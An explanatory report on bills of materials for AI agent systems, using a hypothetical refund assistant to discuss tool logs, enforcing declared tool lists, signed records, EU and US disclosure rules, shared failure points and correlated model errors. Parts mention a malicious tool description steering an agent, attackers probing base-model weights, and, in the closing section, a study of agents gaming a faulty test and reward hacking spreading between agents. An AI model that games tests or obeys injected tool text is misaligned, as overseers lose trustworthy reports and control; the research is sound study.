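In a test with 42 attacks among 302 tasks, Uber's system caught 67% of the attacks and raised no false alarms. The test did not check whether the system's logs contain every tool call. The system also found hundreds of exposed credentials in employees' sessions, which shows how sensitive such logs can be. The refund assistant's log would contain customers' messages, so the shop should copy only names, versions and hashes from it into the bill of materials.

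### When the agent chooses its tools during a task

The planner may use one tool for a simple refund and several for a disputed one. A more independent agent might search a public registry and connect to a server its developers have never heard of. No list written beforehand can show exactly which tools such an agent will use.

The shop could declare which tools and sub-agents the assistant is allowed to use. Reviewers can examine this list before anything goes wrong, and it includes tools the assistant needs only once a year. But a declaration doesn't stop the assistant from using something else, and it goes out of date when a server changes.

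A log of the tools the assistant actually used avoids both problems, but it records a tool only after the assistant has used it. If the shop collected its log every hour, as Uber does, the assistant could send many emails through an unknown server before anyone noticed. A short log also omits rarely used tools, which makes the system look simpler than it is.

The declared and observed lists are most useful together. If a tool appears only in the observed list, nobody approved it, and the shop should investigate. A tool that appears only in the declared list is a permission the assistant may not need, but the shop should check a long enough period before removing it.

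The third option is to enforce the declared list. Before each call, a program outside the model checks whether the requested tool is in $D$ and refuses the call if it isn't. If this works, $O$ contains nothing outside $D$. The declared list is then complete in the sense that it limits what the assistant can do, though it doesn't predict what the assistant will do on a given task.

This works only if every call passes through the check. A tool that runs any code the planner writes, or opens any web address, gives the planner a way around the check. The check also covers only the shop's own system. The vendor's fraud-check agent is on the list, but it may choose its own tools and sub-agents, which only the vendor can restrict.

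Little measured evidence supports this kind of check. Radanliev and colleagues leave automatic blocking of jobs with vulnerable components to future work. Uber's system blocks some credential leaks in real time, and 97.2% of its detections were correct, but it looks for credentials rather than restricting which tools an agent may use.

Even with all three measures, a bill of materials can't capture system state that changes with every message. It can stay current for the software parts that Friedman and Leiserson want it to cover, such as the agent infrastructure, because those change when someone releases or installs a new version. The planner's memory of a conversation and its choice of tool for one customer belong in the log.

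### The refund assistant after a tool update

Suppose the email company releases version 3.3 of its server on June 20. The new version adds a tool called "look up contact", which searches old messages for a person's address. It also changes the description of "send email" to recommend looking up the address first. Nobody at the shop changes anything, but the planner reads the new description and starts looking up addresses before sending email, so by the next day the two lists differ.

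| Item | Declared on June 1 | Observed on June 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Email server version | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Hash of the tool descriptions | Hash of the June 1 list | A different hash |
| "Send email" | Allowed | 52 calls |
| "Look up contact" | Not listed | 47 calls |
| Fraud-check agent | Allowed | 60 calls |
| Tools behind the fraud-check agent | Unknown (withheld) | Not visible to the shop |

The update could do harm even though it isn't malicious. The planner used to email the address on the customer's account. Now it may find another customer with the same name and send that person the details of somebody else's refund. The new tool works only because the shop never replaced its email key with a send-only one.

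A check that compares only tool names would block "look up contact" but still let the planner read the new advice. The planner might then waste time trying to follow it, or give up on the email. Comparing the description hash would also catch the edited text, but the shop has to do this before the planner sees the new list. Otherwise, a malicious description could influence how the planner uses its other tools, even if the check refuses every call to the new tool.

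The strictest response to a changed hash is to disconnect the email server until someone reviews the update, but customers get no emails in the meantime. A less strict option is to keep showing the planner the descriptions from June 1 and block any new tools. The assistant can then keep sending emails, provided version 3.3 still accepts the same inputs. If the shop's staff approve the update, they add the new tool and hash to the declared list and publish a new record.

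### Signing and numbering the record

Each record needs its own identity so that readers can tell an old one from a new one. For example, Wang, Wu and colleagues print part of a CycloneDX record that begins with a unique serial number, a version number and a timestamp, followed by the name and version of the generator. If the author later corrects a mistake, the serial number stays the same and the version number goes up by one.

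The June 1 record was right when the shop wrote it, so the shop should treat the email update as a change rather than a correction, and issue a new record while keeping the old one. If a customer complains in August about an email from June 10, the shop needs to know which tools the assistant had on June 10.

The shop signs a record the same way a developer signs a model's weights. In the system that Vandendriessche and colleagues built, a customer can upload a record and have the platform check its format, signature and linked attestation. The platform can also recompute the hashes of the stored files. It currently signs everything with a single key, so the theft of that key would put every developer's records in doubt. The team suggests giving each organisation its own key, which it could keep in dedicated hardware.

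A separate program should collect and sign the log, and the refund assistant should have no access to that program or its key. If the assistant could sign its own log, an attacker who took control of the planner could leave out their own tool calls and sign the rest.

A valid signature doesn't show that a record is current. The signature on a June 1 record will still be valid in December, so a supplier could hand over an old record, either by mistake or to hide a component it added later. Customers should check the timestamp and ask the supplier to confirm which record is the latest.

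Radanliev and colleagues go further and tie each record to the work that the system did. They join the record, the output, the program and its settings together and compute one hash with SHA-256, a standard hash function:

$$H = \text{SHA-256}(\text{record} + \text{output} + \text{program} + \text{settings})$$

If someone later swaps in an older record, its hash won't match. The shop could store a hash of the current record for every refund decision, somewhere the assistant can't change it. An investigator could then confirm which record was in force when the assistant approved a particular refund, including which tool descriptions the planner had read.

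## Who must supply the information

Even a signed and current record has entries that only other companies can fill in. The refund assistant's record lists developer B's training data and the fraud-check agent's model as withheld, and no scanner can recover either. The law and the shop's contracts determine whether it can demand this information.

Most of the relevant laws require a company to keep information and show it to an authority that asks, but few require the company to give anything to its customers.

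| Rule | Who has to act | What they have to do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models | Keep documentation for authorities, inform companies that build on the model, publish a summary of the training data | August 2, 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 25(4) | Developers of high-risk systems and their suppliers | Agree in writing what information and help the supplier will give | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
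| EU AI Act, Annex IV | Developers of high-risk systems | Keep a technical file and show it to authorities on request | The same two dates |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of products with digital elements | Keep an SBOM and show it to authorities on request | December 11, 2027 |
| US medical-device law | Makers of "cyber devices" | Submit an SBOM before selling the device | March 2023 |
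| US connected-vehicle rule | Carmakers and importers | Certify that they checked their supply chain, and keep the evidence | March 17, 2025 |
| G7 list for AI | Nobody | Voluntary guidance | Not applicable |

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems start on one date for uses such as screening job applicants and on a later date for AI built into regulated products. The Act originally scheduled all its rules to apply by August 2, 2027, but the EU postponed the high-risk ones in July 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

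### What model developers owe

General-purpose models, such as large language models, can go into many kinds of systems. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires their developers to document how they trained and tested the model and to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request. Developers must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do. ai-act-law.eu's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of this information, starting with the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policies, its release date and the versions of relevant software.

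A model provider's duty to inform companies that build on its model doesn't depend on how risky their systems are. Suppose the shop sells to customers in the EU, so that the Act covers its assistant. Refunds are probably not a high-risk use, but provider A would still have to make this documentation available to the shop. The fraud-check vendor could get the same documentation, since its agent also runs on A's model. But Article 53 doesn't require the vendor to tell the shop that it uses A's model.

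Developers can demonstrate compliance by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Its signatories commit to keeping their model documentation up to date and sharing the relevant parts with companies that build on the model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

Open-weight models are exempt from both documentation duties if the licence is free and open-source and the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. Models that the Act classes as a systemic risk don't qualify. The exemption doesn't cover the public summary of training data, so developer B may have to publish one even though the shop's record marks the data as withheld.

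The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the summary describes public and private datasets and lists all the large public ones. The summary is meant largely for copyright holders who want to know what kinds of content went into a model. The shop could replace its "unknown" entry with a link to the summary and a partial list. It should also look in the summary for text generated by provider A's model, which might be a hidden link between the checker and the planner.

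### What component suppliers owe

The developer of a high-risk system needs information about its tools and services as well as its models. The European Commission's *Article 25* requires the developer and each supplier to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the supplier will provide. The AI Act doesn't list the information, but requires it to be enough for the developer to comply. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements. Tools other than general-purpose models are exempt if the supplier offers them to the public under a free and open-source licence.

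This arrangement works poorly for agents. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) considers an agent that calls an outside web service, such as a search engine, during a task. The company behind the service may not know that a high-risk system is using it, so it has had no reason to sign an agreement. The exemption wouldn't usually help either, because a web service can be free to use without being open-source.

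Schnurr compares two ways to move information along the chain. The developer could make an agreement with every supplier, however distant, or each company could ask its own suppliers and pass on the answers. The wording of Article 25(4) suggests the first. But a developer can't sign an agreement with a company it has never heard of, so Schnurr recommends the second.

Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the developer concerning the high-risk system. Otherwise, rules for high-risk AI could spread to much of the digital economy. Suppliers could rule out high-risk uses in their terms, but this wouldn't excuse a supplier that had such a contract and knew about and accepted the high-risk use.

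This is probably the only workable reading for long chains, but it makes tracing dependencies fragile, because a single company that doesn't ask its own suppliers can leave all the suppliers behind it unknown. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) largely doesn't cover those earlier links. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave the paper support or input, and large suppliers would benefit from a narrower duty, but the problem of unknown suppliers exists regardless of who benefits from the solution.

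A related duty applies when somebody turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, for instance by using a general chatbot to rank job applicants. Under the amended Article 25(2), the original developer must then provide technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The developer is exempt if it clearly stated in advance that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one, so many suppliers will have good reason to add that statement to their terms.

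### What regulators can obtain

The technical file for a high-risk system overlaps with an AIBOM. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the file to describe software versions, any third-party models or tools and how the developer used or modified them, how the components fit together, and where the training data came from. It doesn't require a machine-readable format or explicitly require the components' own dependencies, so a file that satisfies a regulator could still be useless to a vulnerability scanner.

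*Article 21*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the developer to hand over the documentation when an authority makes a reasoned request. If the authority still can't get the information it needs about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office for it. Under the Act's original wording, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the AI Office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. Regulators can use this route when a supplier won't cooperate, but only for one investigation at a time.

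The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to produce an SBOM. According to *SBOMs Under Pressure* (Trent, 2026), it must be in a common machine-readable format and include at least the top-level dependencies, and manufacturers must show it to authorities on a reasoned request but don't have to publish it. The Act doesn't name a format, but a guideline from Germany's cybersecurity agency, which recommends CycloneDX or SPDX, has become the practical reference.

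At this depth, which was also the 2021 US minimum, an SBOM for the refund assistant would list the gateway library but could leave out every package that library uses. The shop probably wouldn't have to produce an SBOM, because it built the assistant for itself and doesn't sell it. Companies that sell software to the shop would have to provide SBOMs to the authorities, but not to the shop.

Since September 11, 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with the first report due within 24 hours. Trent notes that a manufacturer can't reliably do this without knowing which of its products contain the affected component. The reporting rule may therefore lead companies to improve their SBOMs more than a year before the SBOM duty begins.

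### The United States and India

US medical-device law is stricter than the EU rules about handing over the SBOM. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration may refuse to accept an application if its SBOM is deficient. The SBOM must cover commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software. An AI product that counts as a medical device, or goes into one, can therefore be legally required to have an SBOM, though the law does not separately require an AIBOM.

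Federal purchasing rules, by contrast, have loosened. Two memoranda from the White House budget office had told agencies to collect attestations from software suppliers and, where appropriate, SBOMs. In January 2026 the office withdrew both and let each agency decide what to ask for based on risk. An agency can still demand an SBOM, but suppliers no longer face a single government-wide rule.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, followed on June 2. Friedman and Leiserson cite it as an example of governments acting on AI risk, but their memo, from the same month, still treats an AIBOM requirement as something for policymakers to write.

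Some laws and guidance outside the EU cover training data or AIBOMs more directly. California's AB 2013, a 2024 law effective January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, included AIBOMs in its July 2025 technical guidelines, alongside bills of materials for software and hardware.

### What the shop could still ask for

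With these rules in force, the shop could fill some of its gaps but would have to negotiate for others.

| Missing information | Who has it | What EU law gives the shop |
|---|---|---|
| What the planner's model can and can't do | Provider A | Documentation under Article 53 |
| What data developer B used | Developer B | A public summary, if the Act covers the model |
| What software runs the email tools | Email company | Probably nothing |
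| Which model the fraud-check agent uses | Fraud-check vendor | Probably nothing |

The last two rows depend on the contracts. The shop could ask the vendor to name its model provider and give notice before switching. A small vendor might agree to keep a customer, but one with thousands of customers could easily refuse. If the shop screened job applicants instead of refund requests, Article 25(4) would strengthen its position from December 2027, although the two companies would still have to work out what information is "necessary".

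### Agreeing on fields first, or asking questions first

Friedman and Leiserson describe two routes to wider disclosure. In the supply-side route, software companies, buyers, researchers and governments first agree on the minimum fields of an AIBOM. In the demand-side route, governments and large buyers require suppliers to know what is in their products and answer questions about it, before anyone has settled on a format.

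The payment card industry already has a demand-side requirement. Its security standard requires companies to keep an inventory of their custom software and its third-party components, but doesn't prescribe the fields. Friedman and Leiserson offer similar wording for AI contracts, under which the supplier would keep an inventory of "software, models, datasets, retrieval resources, tools, and services" that lets it quickly assess new risks. This wording covers agent systems better than their proposed AIBOM fields, which describe only models and datasets.

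A customer could then ask whether a newly reported flaw affects the product, or whether the product contains a particular component. The supplier could answer without disclosing the rest of its inventory. Friedman and Leiserson compare this arrangement to a US procurement law under which contractors certify that they don't use hardware components from three named Chinese companies.

Without buyers who insist on AIBOMs, the effort to agree on their fields could look like an academic exercise and lose the people it needs. It would also have no natural deadline, while companies keep building AI into important systems. If governments require AIBOMs before there is agreement on the fields, different buyers will ask for different things. Suppliers would then have to present the same data in several ways, and might oppose AIBOMs altogether.

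A rule that requires only an internal inventory avoids the argument about formats, but customers have to trust that the inventory exists and is good enough. Friedman and Leiserson suggest that contract law and penalties for false claims could deter dishonest suppliers if the requirements are clear, but they worry that vague requirements would give suppliers too little reason to collect the data.

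They therefore recommend pursuing both routes on a fixed timetable. Their sample legislation gives officials 540 days to settle the minimum elements and another 180 days to update the purchasing rules. Even if everyone met those deadlines, the rules would not require an AIBOM in new contracts for almost two years. The duty to keep an inventory and answer questions could start much sooner.

Starting with questions seems sensible for agent systems because the fields for tools and sub-agents are still unsettled, but customers have to know what to ask. The shop would learn about the fraud-check agent's model only if it thought to ask whether the vendor uses provider A. With a full list, anyone could find the connection by comparing the list with the shop's own record.

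### Objections to disclosure

Suppliers' most obvious objection is that an AIBOM could expose trade secrets. The AI Act addresses this concern somewhat unevenly. The trade-secret clause in Article 25 mentions paragraphs 2 and 3 but not paragraph 4, which covers component suppliers. For those suppliers, Schnurr relies on one of the Act's recitals, which explain the Act but are not binding.

Schnurr proposes matching how information is disclosed to how sensitive it is. A supplier could publish a component's purpose and main functions, share test results under a confidentiality agreement, and show details of its data sources only to a regulator or a trusted third party. Telling a regulator instead of the customer would need new official guidance, because the duty in Article 25(4) is owed to the developer of the high-risk system.

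A trusted third party could verify that the fraud-check vendor manages its risks well, but this alone wouldn't help the shop trace its dependencies. The third party would also have to compare the vendor's suppliers with the shop's and warn the shop about any overlap. It could do this without revealing the vendor's prompt, tools or training data.

Another objection is that a list of components helps attackers choose a target. Such concerns influenced the US Commerce Department's rule on connected vehicles. Morgan Lewis reports that the draft would have made companies file a software or hardware bill of materials every year. The department dropped that requirement after receiving comments that the information was sensitive. Companies now certify that they have checked their supply chain and provide their evidence if the department asks.

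The objection that disclosure helps attackers is fairly weak for software that customers install, since an attacker can get a copy and scan it. It is stronger for hosted services, where outsiders can't see the components. But the name of a model provider is much less useful to an attacker than a description of an unfixed flaw, so a supplier can reasonably share the name with customers while keeping the flaw private until a fix is ready.

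Cost is a more serious problem for small suppliers. Schnurr warns that a supplier with many customers could receive a flood of broad requests, and that some suppliers may stop selling to developers of high-risk systems. Publishing one standard record would answer many of these requests. Schnurr also suggests that the amount of information a developer can request should depend on how much the component affects the system's risks. A developer could then ask for far more information about a model that ranks job applicants than about the library that formats the results.

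The 2026 amendments to the AI Act extend a simplified way of setting up a quality management system to all small and medium-sized companies. This should save them some paperwork, but it doesn't give customers the information they ask for about components.

The last objection is that companies will produce the records only to satisfy the rules. Friedman and Leiserson point out that it is easy to check whether a bill of materials exists and is well formed. This makes a requirement easy to enforce, but it also lets a supplier pass with a valid file that is of little use. If a buyer finds a component that the file omits, the omission could be a breach of contract. The risk of a breach is a reasonable deterrent for software that the buyer can inspect, but a much weaker one for a remote agent.

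A record can also be inadequate even when everyone acts in good faith. SBOM generators already miss code that developers copy by hand, and Trent describes AI coding tools that copy a vulnerable function from an open-source library and reword it. A regulator who compared the SBOM with the project's dependency files would find no discrepancy.

### How many companies share or use AIBOMs

Friedman and Leiserson's evidence on adoption mostly concerns the availability of tools. They mention several companies that sell AIBOM services and at least two open-source projects that produce AIBOMs. They also know of more than one major contractor that says it already keeps AIBOMs internally, possibly because it expects the government to require them. For ordinary SBOMs, more than 24 commercial and open-source products were signed up for a CISA showcase in 2024, and the security company Cybeats lists 88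 related standards and regulations.

These numbers are weak evidence of how often suppliers share AIBOMs with customers. A contractor can keep an AIBOM for every system without showing one to a customer, and a customer can collect AIBOMs from many suppliers without loading any of them into a scanner. A useful survey would separately count the suppliers that keep AIBOMs, the suppliers that share them and the buyers that use them. Friedman and Leiserson themselves describe practical implementation as "nascent".

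There is at least some demand for the underlying information. Schnurr reports that companies building AI systems are already asking their suppliers how they will handle the high-risk obligations, well before those rules apply.

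## Finding shared failure points in the dependency graph

Suppose the fraud-check vendor sends the shop a bill of materials for its agent. The shop can then look for shared failure points, which are components whose failure would disable or corrupt several parts that the shop meant to be independent. It needs both its own record and the vendor's, because its dependency graph ends at the fraud-check agent, where the vendor's begins.

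### Merging the records and searching the graph

The shop puts every component and arrow from both records into one graph. It then works out which entries with different names refer to the same component, and searches for components that a particular function can't work without.

Matching names is the step most likely to go wrong. The shop may have recorded provider A's model under the name in its settings file, while the vendor recorded the cloud company that resells it. If nobody notices, the merged graph lists one model as two, and the fraud check looks independent of the planner. Treating two different components as one is less serious, since it causes a false alarm that somebody can investigate. A matching program should therefore show doubtful pairs to a person.

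The entries also have to be specific enough, so it helps to record the cloud company, service and region separately. Two models might run with the same company in different regions. A power cut in one region would stop only one of them, but a fault in the company's login system could stop both.

A component is reachable from the assistant if a chain of arrows leads from the assistant to it. Only some reachable components are single points of failure, meaning that every set of components that can perform the function includes them.

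Ordinary dependency arrows don't contain enough information to find single points of failure. If the assistant has arrows to two models, it might need both or only one of them, and the shop has to record which. For example, it might record that either model can handle refunds alone, but that no refund is paid without a fraud score. A program can then remove one component at a time and check whether the shop can still pay refunds.

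| Component that fails | Result using the shop's record alone | Result after adding the vendor's record |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway library | Refunds stop | Refunds stop |
| Provider A's model | The checker's model takes over | Refunds stop, because the fraud check needs it |
| Checker's model | Provider A's model takes over | Provider A's model takes over |
| Fraud-check agent | Refunds stop | Refunds stop |
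| Email tool server | Refunds continue, but customers hear nothing | Refunds continue, but customers hear nothing |

The second row shows why merging the records is useful. The shop paid for a spare model, but that model doesn't help with refunds when provider A is down.

A program can also remove components two at a time to find pairs whose joint failure would be dangerous. This is quick for most agent systems. The median project in the study by Wang, Hou and colleagues had 17 components, so there are only 136 pairs to test.

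### How much a second model helps

The value of a spare model is easiest to see with the fraud check left out. Suppose each model route fails 1% of the time, and the two fail independently. The chance that both are down at once is the product of the two:

$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001 = 0.01\%$$

This is about 53 minutes a year. But both routes pass through the gateway, which fails 0.5% of the time. Refunds stop if the gateway fails, or if the gateway works (99.5% of the time) and both models are down:

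$$0.005 + 0.995 \times 0.0001 = 0.0050995 \approx 0.51\%$$

This is about 45 hours a year, and the gateway causes 98% of it. A third model would make almost no difference. It would help much more to let the assistant call provider A directly whenever the gateway fails. Refunds would then stop only if the gateway and provider A failed together, or if the gateway worked and both models failed:

$$0.005 \times 0.01 + 0.995 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.015\%$$

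The next calculation includes the fraud check and assumes that provider A's own outages cause all the failures on the planner's route. If the gateway is the only way to reach the models, refunds need both the gateway and provider A to be working. They therefore fail $1 - 0.995 \times 0.99$ of the time, or about 1.5%, with or without the spare model.

These calculations are correct only if nothing else connects the components. If both models also ran in the same data centre, the real figures would be worse.

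### The Cloudflare outage of June 2025

Cloudflare runs security and computing services for about a fifth of all websites. *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) describes an incident in which many of these services failed together for almost two and a half hours. The services relied on Workers KV, which stores settings and login data for other Cloudflare products. Workers KV kept its central data partly with an outside cloud provider, which had its own outage. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, identifies that provider as Google Cloud.

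Three of the products that failed were for AI:

- Workers AI, which runs models for customers, failed on every request because it gets its settings and routing information from Workers KV.
- AutoRAG, which searches documents for a model, went down because it uses Workers AI.
- AI Gateway, which also gets its settings from Workers KV, failed on up to 97% of requests.

AI Gateway is the closest match to the refund assistant. At the worst point, a customer who used it to reach two model providers would have lost nearly all calls to both, even if both providers were working normally.

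A fallback at another company could have failed too. CRN's *Cloudflare Blames Google Cloud For Mass Services Outages* lists Vertex AI, Google's platform for running models, among the affected Google products. A business that used Workers AI and kept Vertex AI as a fallback would have had two suppliers that both depended on Google Cloud. It could have found this shared dependency in a graph only if Cloudflare had disclosed where Workers KV stored its data.

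Cloudflare's customers had an emergency override for WARP, the company's program for connecting devices securely. The override also depended on Workers KV, so it was unavailable when they might have needed it.

Graph analysis could have revealed these connections, but Cloudflare already knew about the main one. In *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance*, Robinson and Trautmann explain that the service used to store everything with two outside providers. Earlier in 2025, the company dropped one of them to simplify its operations, with "awareness of the increased risk profile". It saw the arrangement as temporary while it built its own storage. A graph might still have helped customers who had no say in the decision.

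### Identical copies and simultaneous outages

Many copies of a component can also fail together. On November 18, 2025, a file that Cloudflare sends to every machine in its network doubled in size. According to Cloudflare (2025), the larger file exceeded a limit in the software that reads it, which made the software crash. The crash disrupted most core traffic for about three hours. Semafor's *Cloudflare outage takes down large parts of the internet* (2025) lists Claude and ChatGPT among the services affected. A graph that counted Cloudflare's machines would have shown a lot of redundancy, even though they all loaded the same file.

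Different products from one AI company can share a weak point in the same way. On July 23, 2026, a network maintenance failure at an infrastructure provider disrupted ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the service developers use to call OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI (2026). All three had problems again two days later, which OpenAI (2026) attributed to a configuration update that disrupted an internal login service. If the shop relied on OpenAI's models and planned to have staff paste claims into ChatGPT during an outage, the plan would probably have failed on both days.

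Services that fail together do not necessarily share a dependency. On September 3, 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had outages. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* reports that Claude's and Grok's began within minutes of each other, and OpenAI's more than an hour later. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "compute partners". Its statement, reproduced in Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026), does not name them.

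Anthropic is one likely candidate. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX rents that data centre to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. A customer who saw this dependency in a graph would have good reason to ask whether Claude is a suitable backup for Grok. The dependency wouldn't establish what caused the outages that day, however. Anthropic cited an infrastructure issue and OpenAI a routing error, and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) found no public confirmation of a common cause.

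Systems can fail at the same time by coincidence. During Cloudflare's November 2025 outage, its status page also went down, although the page ran entirely on other companies' infrastructure. Some of Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack on both, but the two failures turned out to be unrelated.

### When both models are wrong

An outage is easy to notice. But if the planner approves a false claim and the checker agrees, the assistant pays it without raising an alert.

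Suppose each model errs on 10% of claims. If their errors were independent, both would err on $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$. To include correlation, let $X$ be 1 when the planner errs and 0 when it doesn't, and let $Y$ be the same for the checker. Both have an average of $p = 0.1$. The product $XY$ is 1 only when both err, so its average is the probability of a joint error. The covariance of $X$ and $Y$ is therefore $P(\text{both err}) - p^2$. Each has a variance of $p(1-p)$, and correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations:

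$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{both err}) - p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

Rearranging this and setting $\rho = 0.5$ gives

$$P(\text{both err}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p) = 0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.09 = 0.055 = 5.5\%$$

The two models would both be wrong on 550 of 10,000 claims instead of 100. When the planner is wrong, the checker is also wrong 55% of the time.

If two models can only approve or refuse a claim, they always agree when both are wrong. If they also have to calculate an amount, they can give different wrong answers, and the disagreement might prompt staff to check the claim. It therefore matters both how often models are wrong together and how often they give the same wrong answer, but studies tend to measure only one of these.

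### How often language models err together

A correlation of 0.5 is high but realistic. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested up to 67 models from 21 providers, including several of the strongest public models of mid-2026. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.53 on a set of mathematics problems, 0.27 on programming problems and 0.25 on multiple-choice science questions. With a correlation of 0.25, the planner and checker would err together on about 3.3% of claims.

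All 67 models failed on 17 of the 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. On each multiple-choice science question, at least one model was right. When Chen asked the same kind of question without answer options, every model was wrong on 10 out of 79. Guessing probably explains some of this difference, since one of dozens of models will often pick the right option by luck. A refund assistant that writes its own proposals is closer to the version without options.

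Chen also proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often three or more models fail together, so the shop has to count those failures directly. Suppose it adds a third model that errs on 10% of claims and has a correlation of 0.5 with each of the others. Every pair then errs together on 5.5% of claims, but all three could err together on anything from 1% to 5.5%. If all three err together on only 1%, exactly two err on another 13.5%, so a majority vote would be wrong on 14.5% of claims, compared with 10% for a single model.

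Another way to express the problem is to ask how many independent opinions a panel is worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. With $k$ models and an average error correlation of $\bar{\rho}$, the number of effective votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

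The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. An unlimited number of similar models would be worth only about 2.6. By the same formula, a planner and checker with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.3 votes. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer and deliberately included sentences that people disagree about, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. This objection is weaker for legal questions with an official answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored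 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one of the 15 chose the right answer.

### How much of this a lineage graph could reveal

A good bill of materials can show the shop which models share a developer or a parent, but the evidence suggests that these links account for only a small part of models' tendency to err together.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% if they had chosen at random. Agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points higher for models with the same architecture, so most of the excess had some other source. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even across companies and architectures.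 A team that picks the two best models available may therefore get less independence than it expects.

Chen's more recent models show a similarly small effect. The average correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 between families on a mixed set of questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Their errors correlated at about 0.65 after adjustments for extreme values, with no clear difference between models of the same family and others.

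Similar training data is a plausible reason for the models' shared errors, because most developers use much the same public text. Even a complete list of datasets might not show this overlap, since two differently named collections can contain many of the same pages. Both models may also get the shop's difficult claims wrong simply because those claims are harder, regardless of how the models were trained.

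Kim and colleagues simulated how this could affect job applicants. Each of 20 employers used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, so error may not explain the whole difference, but applying to 20 employers still gave applicants far fewer than 20 independent chances.

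### Flaws inherited from a shared base model

Lineage is more useful when one model directly derives from another. Kim and colleagues found that when a Llama model for text and images and a related text-only model were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. The developer had apparently built the first model on the text-only one, so it inherited that model's mistakes along with its knowledge.

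An attacker can download developer B's original weights and search in private for claims that make the model approve a bad refund. Some of those claims may also work on the shop's fine-tuned checker. Fine-tuning could remove the weakness, but the shop can't assume it did without testing. If researchers publish such a flaw in B's model, the first models to test are those recorded as derived from it.

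The planner and the fraud-check agent also share a dependency, since both use provider A's model. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) notes that agents with the same base model and prompt often make the same systematic errors. The vendor's agent has its own prompt, which may reduce this overlap. Still, a false claim that misleads the planner is more likely to get past this fraud check than past one that uses an unrelated model.

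Some of these links are undisclosed. Kim and colleagues tested one model from Google and one from the company Writer that were both wrong on about 22% of questions. The models gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those, differing on only about four of roughly 3,100. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. Their agreement doesn't prove that one model derives from the other, but it is a good reason to run a lineage test.

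### Mistakes that spread from agent to agent

Agents can also fail together because they read each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Vaid gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that rejected correct code, and told them not to write code just to pass it. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. The rate rose to 94% when they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result.

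An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that saw those cheats still went on to cheat.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could read the latest code from six neighbours. Vaid had one agent in each network cheat in every round. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share of cheats after three rounds was 12%.

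Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. All the agents in the networks ran the same model, so the result doesn't show how easily cheating passes between different models. Models varied a good deal, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. None of the agents in the networks cheated on a second problem.

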